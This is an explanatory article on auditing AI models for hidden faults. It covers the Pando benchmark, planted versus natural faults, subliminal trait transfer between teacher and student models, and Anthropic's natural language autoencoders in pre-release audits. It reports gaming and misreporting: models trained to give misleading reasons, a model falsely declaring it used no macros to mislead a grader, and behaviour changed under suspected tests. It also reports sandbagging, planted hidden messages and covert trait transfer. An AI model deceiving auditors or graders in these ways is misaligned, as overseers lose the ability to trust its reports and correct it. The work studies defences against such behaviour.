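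One of the three settings is about breaking a safety policy. The model reads ten facts about a situation, such as whether logging is on, how closely people are overseeing it and how risky the request is. Its rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The simplest rules use one fact and the hardest use four.

A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a confident but false reason based on facts that their rule ignores. Suppose the request above also comes from an unauthorised user with a low trust score. A misleading model answers yes and gives these facts about the user as its reason. The explanation fits this decision, so an auditor could only show that it is false by looking at other cases.

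The auditor, an AI system built on OpenAI models, sees ten of the audited model's decisions. In some conditions it also gets the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. It then predicts the model's decisions on 90 new inputs, where guessing would be right about half the time.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Let A(D, V) be the highest accuracy that any auditor could achieve with D and V, and A(D, V, W) the highest with the tool as well. Then

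0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows everything else. The left-hand side of the formula holds because an auditor can always ignore a tool. The right-hand side means that a tool can improve predictions only if it reveals something that the model's conduct and explanation have not.

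As an invented example, suppose a model breaks the policy either whenever oversight is low (rule A) or whenever logging is off (rule B). An auditor has seen two decisions that fit both rules, so the rules are equally likely. If low oversight and disabled logging each occur half the time, independently, the rules give the same answer on half of all inputs. The auditor predicts the model's behavior correctly on those inputs and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 75%.

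- A perfect tool names the right rule every time, and accuracy rises to 100%. The tool removes 0.69 units of uncertainty (the natural logarithm of 2) on half of the inputs, an average of 0.35. The formula allows a gain of up to √(0.35 ÷ 2), or about 42 points, and the actual gain is 25.
- A weak tool names the right rule 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 80%, a gain of 5 points. The average information is only about 0.01, and the limit is about 7 points.
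- If the model truthfully explains that it answered yes because logging was off, the auditor already knows the rule. The information is zero, and even a perfect tool adds nothing.

The last case matters most for judging an interpretability tool. If the model would have answered truthfully, a tool can look impressive without revealing anything the auditor couldn't have learned by asking.

Pando's results, averaged over all the rules, follow this pattern. The figures are the percentage of new decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.

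| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradient method | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
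| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked better than any inspection method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a computation, never improved on the ten decisions alone by more than half a point.

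A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, so it shows which facts the decision depends on. The other tools mostly show which facts the model has registered. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact was being examined, and only 2% from whether that fact was part of the rule. For relevance patching, 56% came from whether the fact was part of the rule. David Bau drew this distinction between the information a network contains and the information it uses.

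The gradient methods were better at finding the relevant facts than at predicting decisions. On a 100-point measure of whether the auditor had named the right facts, relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the decisions alone. But predicting decisions also requires knowing a rule's cut-off points, which ten examples rarely reveal. With four-fact rules, all the methods were right only 57% to 61% of the time. An auditor might know that a model's decisions depend on whether logging is on without being able to say what it will do when logging is off.

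Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent work on improving the auditor. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, gained another 1 to 2 points, and found no new kind of signal.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these results come from deliberately planted faults, usually produced by a short burst of training on a single theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 such models, shows that this kind of training leaves the theme visible in the activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. A fault that built up gradually over long and varied training might leave no such trace, in which case success at finding planted faults would be little evidence that the same methods can find real ones.

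Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on faults that nobody had planted. Their system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users, looked for odd behaviour, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of random-number code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts.

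The researchers measured whether each edit changed the behaviour, so they had ground truth without planting anything. They asked an AI auditor to predict the result, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted models. Here none of them improved the auditor's predictions, and this held for auditor models from three companies.

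Their explanation is that a planted fault looks out of place. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active although nothing in the conversation refers to them. In the random-number case, the names and the error were both visible, and the auditor needed to know that the names had caused the error. The tools almost never showed this. Natural language autoencoders described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

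*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field from November, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains. It cites work by Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The review also describes how an agent could look for causes by finding a direction in the activations, steering the model along it and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A developer would have no reason to forbid such interventions, but Karvonen and colleagues had to, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the auditor was supposed to predict.

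Most of the behaviours in this study are mistakes and oddities, and few involve anything like a hidden aim. A model with a secret loyalty might have thoughts about it that don't fit the conversation, as the planted models do. So the study shows that the tools are poor at explaining ordinary behaviour, but is weaker evidence about whether they could find a scheming model.

The way researchers make these models can also distort results in the other direction. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared planted models with the originals they came from on general knowledge, quality of conversation, and how easily a judge could tell their reasoning or activations from the originals'. On a 100-point scale where 100 means indistinguishable from the original, a sample of 80 Pando models scored 85.7 for conversation and 46.7 for the naturalness of their reasoning. Some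 had been trained so heavily on one-word answers that they gave no reason when asked for one.

Wang and colleagues retrained those 80 models with the same hidden rules, using a gentler method that compares pairs of answers, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models with harmless planted quirks, it again worked better on the models that had kept more of the original model's knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Part of the logit lens's failure on Pando may therefore come from damage to the models, in which case the original result understates how well the method works.

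The relationship isn't simple, however. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical models with a planted bias concerning a patient's sex, age or race. When the bias concerned race, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). When it concerned sex, the tool revealed less about models that had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). Wang and colleagues report these as correlations and don't claim that realism itself makes a model easier or harder to read.

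Zhong and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality by pointing out that their models are small, the rules are simple, and the relevant facts are stated in the input. A tool that fails on these models is unlikely to succeed on a real model with a vague aim and no labelled facts. The argument is sound if the planted case is easier for the tool in question. Karvonen and colleagues showed that it is easier for tools that look for something out of place, so those tools' failures on hard planted models count heavily against them. It may not be easier for the logit lens if rough training has scrambled what that tool reads.

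Success on a planted model is limited evidence that a tool would find real faults, because the tool may have detected a trace left by the planting rather than the fault itself. A developer whose tool found nine of ten planted faults has shown that it can work, but can't conclude that it would find nine of ten real ones.

Researchers could also plant the cause of a fault and let the fault develop. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a model trained only on conversations in which the user is right and the model agrees. A model trained this way can go on to agree with users who are wrong. The researchers know what was in the training data, but the fault comes from the model's own generalisation. This is closer to how a successor might acquire a bad habit than training the fault in directly.

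### What a blind audit can establish

An auditor of a model with a planted objective has more tools than any human examiner described so far. It can run many tests, restart each conversation so that the model remembers nothing, write the model's side of the dialogue and read its activations. Even so, the best evidence in AuditBench came mostly from conduct that the auditor elicited by prompting the model many times.

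When a model wrongly passes one of these audits, it is usually because researchers deliberately trained it not to confess. A capable schemer might hide its aims in other ways that no researcher thought to train, and none of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench involves a model that changes its conduct because it suspects an audit.

The benchmarks give less information about false accusations. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one. Shenoy and colleagues found that 33.0% of the answers their add-on produced on two of the UK institute's sandbagging models described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models with other faults. One such answer roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If one model in ten were sandbagging, it would raise the probability from 10% to about 19%. The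 imagined polygraph, at its strict threshold, multiplied the odds by five.

The main advantage of planting objectives is that researchers know what an audit should find, though they can be mistaken. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a fault in their training data had taught many AuditBench models to write the user's reply as well as their own. It appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned. They had to correct the data, retrain the affected models and rerun the experiments. The original Llama model also has quirks, and an agent that reports one of those is marked as failing, although an auditor of a real model would want to know about it.

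Pando comes closest to testing predictions about later conduct, since the auditor has to predict decisions it hasn't seen. But the new inputs are of the same kind as the old ones, and the model has no more power than before. None of these studies audited a model, gave it greater abilities and then checked whether the verdict still held. AuditBench includes two behaviours that would matter most once a model helped to train others. One model slips hidden messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it believes it is producing training data. Another writes reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, with loopholes that a later model could exploit.

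## Traits passed between models through harmless-looking data

Researchers deliberately planted every fault in the blind audits. Models can also pick up traits from one another without anyone intending it, through data that would look harmless to a careful reader. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and Nature published their study in 2026. Because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, a new model could inherit values that nobody chose to pass on.

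### How the student acquires the trait

The experiment uses a "teacher" and a "student", both copies of one original model. It has since been repeated on publicly available models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, and their version runs as follows:

1. Give the teacher a trait. The easiest way is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, which tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
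2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of random numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. This is the student, and it never sees the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, many times and in neutral words, and count the owls.

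A second student gets the same training, but on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. If the first student names owls more often than the second, the difference must come from the numbers.

It often does. The largest effects in the repeat study came from politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model made by Alibaba, named him in about 78% of its answers. The control student named him in about 0.06%. Cloud and colleagues had also passed traits through computer code and written-out reasoning, and one of their traits was a general tendency to misbehave. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of the new training tasks it tried. (Distillation is the usual term for training one model to imitate another's output.)

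### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues backed their experiments with a theorem. Roughly, if teacher and student start from identical weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its answers to number questions depend on u + v, its liking for owls depends on v alone, and both weights start at 0. Raising v to 1 in the teacher increases its liking for owls and also shifts its number answers from 0 to 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to reproduce those number answers. Because the two weights contribute equally, training raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each, where the answers match. The student's liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training included no questions about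 owls.

If the student were a different model whose liking for owls depended on u − v, the same training would give it the same weights but leave its liking at 0. So the numbers carry information about owls only for a model built like the teacher.

The theorem covers a single tiny training step and assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In most experiments, though, the teacher has only received an instruction, and the student takes thousands of steps. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain much of how traits pass to the student in these experiments. They found that the instruction affects the teacher in nearly the same way as adding one fixed direction to its activations, and that training on the numbers gives the student a closely aligned direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing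 the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student.

This account also predicts which traits will pass to students. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the animal's direction to an untrained model. When this made the model favour the animal, students usually acquired the preference too. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and students did not acquire the preference.

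A taste for owls may be unusually easy to represent as a single direction. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues list the simplicity of the traits they studied as a limitation and call for research on more complex ones. Honesty, or loyalty to some outside party, might not fit in a single direction, and so might not pass between models this way, but the misbehaviour result is a reason not to rely on that.

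A shared starting point isn't strictly necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher was asked about a wide range of subjects. Developers usually want wide-ranging training questions, and they often make a new version by training an earlier one further, which gives the two a common starting point.

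### How fragile the effect is

Nearly all the experiments on open models use a low-compute training method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only when they trained add-ons.

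If that holds generally, a developer who trains all of a successor's weights has much less to worry about. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Outsiders can't tell whether the larger models are an exception or whether the service also uses add-ons.

The effect varies, and nobody has yet established why. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost none in the model Ministral 8B. Students based on Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Sequences of single digits passed on traits more strongly than three-digit numbers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Students can also pick up related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favoured one of 30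 colours often made the student favour related colours more, so an examiner who tests only for the teacher's exact trait may miss what the student learned.

### Reading the training data

A developer who knew nothing about the owls and wanted to check whether the student was sound would naturally start by reading the training data, and would find 10,000 lists of numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues used a simple statistical classifier to try to separate numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from control numbers. It scored 0.53 on the index that the polygraph researchers used, barely better than guessing. A more sophisticated classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists surely wouldn't.

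Ordinary prose can also pass on traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the data were faithful paraphrases, which the researchers screened with two judges, keyword filters and a manual check of flagged samples. Two of five animal preferences still passed strongly, and two more weakly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this happens because the signal doesn't lie in what the text means. In its experiments, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

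Tools that use the model detect these traits better than people reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect in number lists to a few rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different next tokens. Hiding those positions during training mostly stopped the transfer. Other researchers have recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for the prompt that best explains the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that finds and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. The data therefore contain evidence of the trait, but finding it requires running the right model over them.

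### Questioning the student

Asking a student model its favourite animal would reveal the inherited preference at once, but a developer has no particular reason to choose that question from thousands of others. Some students also show less direct signs. After training on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, Qwen students gave a proper one-animal answer only about half the time, against 99% before. Students trained on numbers from the politician experiments refused fewer questions about politicians. A tester might notice a problem from these signs without being able to identify it.

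The wording around a question affects a student's answers even more than the question itself. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, each under one of three system prompts, then questioned every student under all three. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves, for add-ons of rank 8. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

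| Prompt during training | Asked under Qwen's usual prompt | Asked with no prompt | Asked under a "You are ChatGPT" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| No prompt | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT" prompt | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

In each column, the student trained under that prompt stands out. The student in the bottom row mentions wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt and in one answer out of a hundred under another, so someone who tested it only under the second prompt would pass it with confidence. The habit is tied to words that the tester left out, and the student isn't pretending as Montes was.

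A developer can avoid this by testing under the prompts used in training, if it has kept them. An outside tester may not know those prompts.

### Comparing the model before and after

A developer can keep the earlier model and run it beside the new one, but an abbot has no copy of the novice as he was when he arrived. The Jesuits come closest to such a comparison by asking a man his entry questions again years later.

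Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after finetuning in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, recorded the activations at the first five tokens, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the results. They then translated the difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One of their 33 models was a student that Cloud and colleagues had trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats. The ten most likely words for this student included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, its joke about a barista and a physicist included "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent identified the preference from these results without asking the student anything.

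Across all 33 models, an agent with these clues and five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91%, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions and no clues. This is one of the clearest results in favor of inspection so far, though only one of the models had learned its trait subliminally.

The trace depends heavily on the training being narrow. When every example shares a theme, a model can do slightly better by keeping that theme active all the time, even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text to the data for each text on the theme, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the general subject. They also compared three models before and after ordinary chat training, which is broad and turns a raw model into an assistant, and found no clear trace. One model did yield a few Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance",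 but the researchers couldn't interpret them without the training data.

The trait can persist as its trace fades. Some of the models had learned to misbehave more broadly from examples of bad financial, medical or sporting advice. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into that training, the trace shrank but the misbehaviour mostly remained. The agent still beat the 50-question baseline on these models, so some evidence of the trait was left.

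Later methods hold up better when unrelated text is mixed in with the themed text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two versions of a model give to every possible next word, and counts which words' scores rise most often. This comparison found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture, up to twice as much unrelated text as themed text. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of them. The method needs the models' output scores but not their activations, so it is closer to watching conduct than to inspection, though it also covers the answers a model nearly gave.

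Deeper access doesn't reliably help in other tests either. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a classifier identified which of five fields a model's extra training came from. It was right 64% of the time using the model's outputs, 61% using activations and 42% using statistics on the changed weights, compared with 20% for guessing. Weights can still be informative to someone who knows what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies inherited traits directly from the add-on by matching it against directions for particular words.

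An examiner who doesn't know what the training was about is also at a disadvantage, because they have to start with neutral prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how far extra training had moved models' activations, and found the shift three to five times larger on prompts about the training's subject than on neutral ones.

### The record of an upbringing

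Besides observing a model's conduct and examining its insides, developers can study its training data and earlier versions. They can keep every text the model learned from, in order, along with the prompts, the graders' scores and snapshots of the model taken during training. Human institutions have no comparable record of a person's development. A security officer has only fragments of a candidate's past, and an abbot relies on what a novice chooses to tell him about his childhood.

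A developer can search a model's training record, or work backwards from an odd habit to the texts that might have taught it. The developer can also repeat part of the training with something left out, and the control student is in effect such a rerun, whereas nobody can raise a novice twice to test whether a particular relative was a bad influence.

Subliminal learning shows that a complete record of a model's training texts can still mislead. The most important fact about the owl student's training is its teacher's instruction, which appears nowhere in the texts the student was trained on. To be useful, the record must also identify the model that wrote each text and the instructions it was following. Since that model probably learned from an older one, its own training record matters too.

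Traits can also pass between models through text that people wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes Logit-Linear Selection, a technique that picks existing examples that agree with a teacher model's trait, rather than generating new ones. Training a model on the selected examples can give it the trait. A developer that uses a model to filter or rank its data would therefore need to record what the model rejected as well as what it kept.

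If a developer knows where data came from, it can take some simple precautions. It could have a model with a different starting point write the training text, or set aside text from any model it has since found to be faulty. Neither precaution is guaranteed to work, because traits can also pass between different models, and the first may mean giving up the model that writes best. But neither requires anyone to understand the numbers.

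The owl experiments also provide unusually good ground truth. The researchers know the teacher's trait, they have a control student, and the trait reaches the student by inheritance rather than by direct training. The experiments don't test a student with more ability or freedom than its teacher. They also follow the trait for only one generation, so they don't show whether it would fade or build up if the student taught the next model.

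## Reading unspoken thoughts before release: Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

A developer had to think of asking about animals to find the owl student's hidden preference. Auditors of a new model usually don't know which fault to look for, or whether there is one. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences without anyone having to ask a question first. The company had already used it in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

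### Turning an activation into text and back

The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs three copies of the model under study. One copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. A second, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to reduce the average error

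L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description, R(z) is the rebuilt activation, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions.

The reported score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L ÷ E‖h − m‖², where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In a toy example with two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.7, 0.7), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.75, 0.65) and (0.65, 0.75), its squared error is 0.005 each time, so the score is 1 − 0.005 ÷ 0.02, or 0.75. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

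This objective does not require readable English. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, and in some early runs the score rose while the text became garbled. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, but because of those summaries, the descriptions begin as one model's guesses about how another model thinks.

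The objective also doesn't require the sentences to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Similarly, if everyone in an office calls a colleague "the Russian", the name reliably picks him out even if he is Ukrainian.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the argument on one publicly released NLA. He used the reconstructor as a judge, with the win going to the description that produced an activation closer to the real one. True descriptions beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that differed in one false claim, they won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points across 35 conversations. That is about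 one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so the NLA may have been unable to separate the two. The judge could also compare each description with the real activation, which a human auditor can't do.

The evidence is against one possible explanation, that the two copies had developed a private code in which ordinary words meant something else. Little was lost when Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small drops in score after paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French.

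### Three oddities in the audits

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One message that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had settled on the idea that the user was "really" a Russian speaker. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

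This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the most convincing of the audit cases because the training record supports the explanation independently of the NLA. However, ordinary use had already exposed the fault, and the NLA shortened the search for its cause.

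The second oddity looked more like dishonesty. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, which trace how one part of a computation affects another, also showed the early answer outweighing the tool's. This supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to hide anything.

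The third case comes from Mythos Preview's training. The model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and described the false line as a trick to mislead it. The model's written reasoning mentioned neither the grader nor the trick. Comparing the line with the code would have shown that it was false, but the NLA also suggested a motive, which an auditor would otherwise have had to guess.

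The researchers tested whether such descriptions track something that drives behaviour by asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula but almost always gave an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made odd answers much more common, and adding a random direction had less effect. The setup is fragile. Small changes to the wording altered the model's choices, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service.

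A similar edit to a description of a half-written poem, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time. Some failures produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. That success rate is still good evidence that the description captured part of the plan, though perhaps not all of it.

### Why a suspected test is a weak test

Opus 4.6 also faced a staged scenario in which it learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to retire it and was having an affair, which gave it the chance to blackmail him. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

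A test of conduct supports predictions about real situations only if the model treats the test as real. If a model suspects that the Kyle scenario is a test, its refusal is little better evidence of good motives than a novice's obedience in front of the senior monk. Evaluation awareness can be harmless, though, because a model may recognise a test and still act from good motives.

Developers can set aside runs in which a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. When the suspicion stays unstated, they have no ground truth for scoring a detection tool, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers therefore changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the NLA's measure moved accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, had the NLA describe each activation, and had a grader look for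 references to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader found at least one. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated a suspicion that it was being tested. The measure flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let them be used in training.

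Second, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations when told it was being tested and its activations under a matched prompt. They added or subtracted that direction as the model worked. In all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it. This check is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, and an inserted suspicion is easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

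Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help interpreting the result. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, the three checks make it likely that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, which is all that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test a fifth of the time. A transcript counts if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, an arbitrary rule that magnifies errors. If one NLA description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would still flag about 5% of transcripts.

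The measure also flagged two of 50 real transcripts (4%) of Anthropic's staff using its coding assistant, a rate the researchers treat as roughly the level of noise. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the model was evidently processing the idea of a test without necessarily believing it was in one.

The measure can also miss suspicion. The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 stated a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it is the closest to a case with a known answer. In that test, the NLA found less awareness than the model stated. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but even for tokens next to a stated suspicion, the NLA's descriptions often didn't mention one.

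A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because asking can prompt the model to reason again about the whole transcript, and because a deceptive model might lie. They hope the verbaliser would report honestly even if the original model wouldn't, since it is trained to encode everything in the activation. This hasn't been tested on a model with a strong reason to hide something.

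### False details, cost and the choice of layer

Anthropic considers false statements the NLA's most important limitation. For a passage on Korean history, the descriptions included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the rhyme experiment, they included quoted lines, such as "Wearing my white jacket", that were not in the prompt. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

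These rules of thumb come from checking descriptions against the text the model was reading, which makes a false quotation easy to catch. Auditors most want statements about motive, such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader," but nobody can check those against the text, so a false one might end up in the report.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the verbaliser invent more. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that standard training on open models makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail. Chen instead trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which kept most of the usefulness and slowed the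 growth in unsupported detail.

NLAs also take a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. Because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of a long task to examine, and may miss the part that mattered.

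Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried an NLA on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden aim of pleasing flawed reward models. According to Anthropic, an AI agent equipped with the NLA identified that aim in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any of the model's training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got chocolate in it, and saw that the NLA's output described this as a known bias of reward models. This is an advance, because earlier tools had helped mainly by leading auditors back to the incriminating documents. Still, at least 85% of attempts failed, and the NLA didn't help the agent find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

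The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a pattern for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network never mentioned reward models, though it did mention particular habits. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

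### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a second tool, which can't invent sentences because it produces only a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to an activation at one layer alters the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at every later one. Then they average over positions and over a thousand passages:

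J = E [ ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer ]

Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the model's usual output step shows which words that activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the activation's effect in one passage. The logit lens leaves out J, and its readings from early layers are mostly unintelligible.

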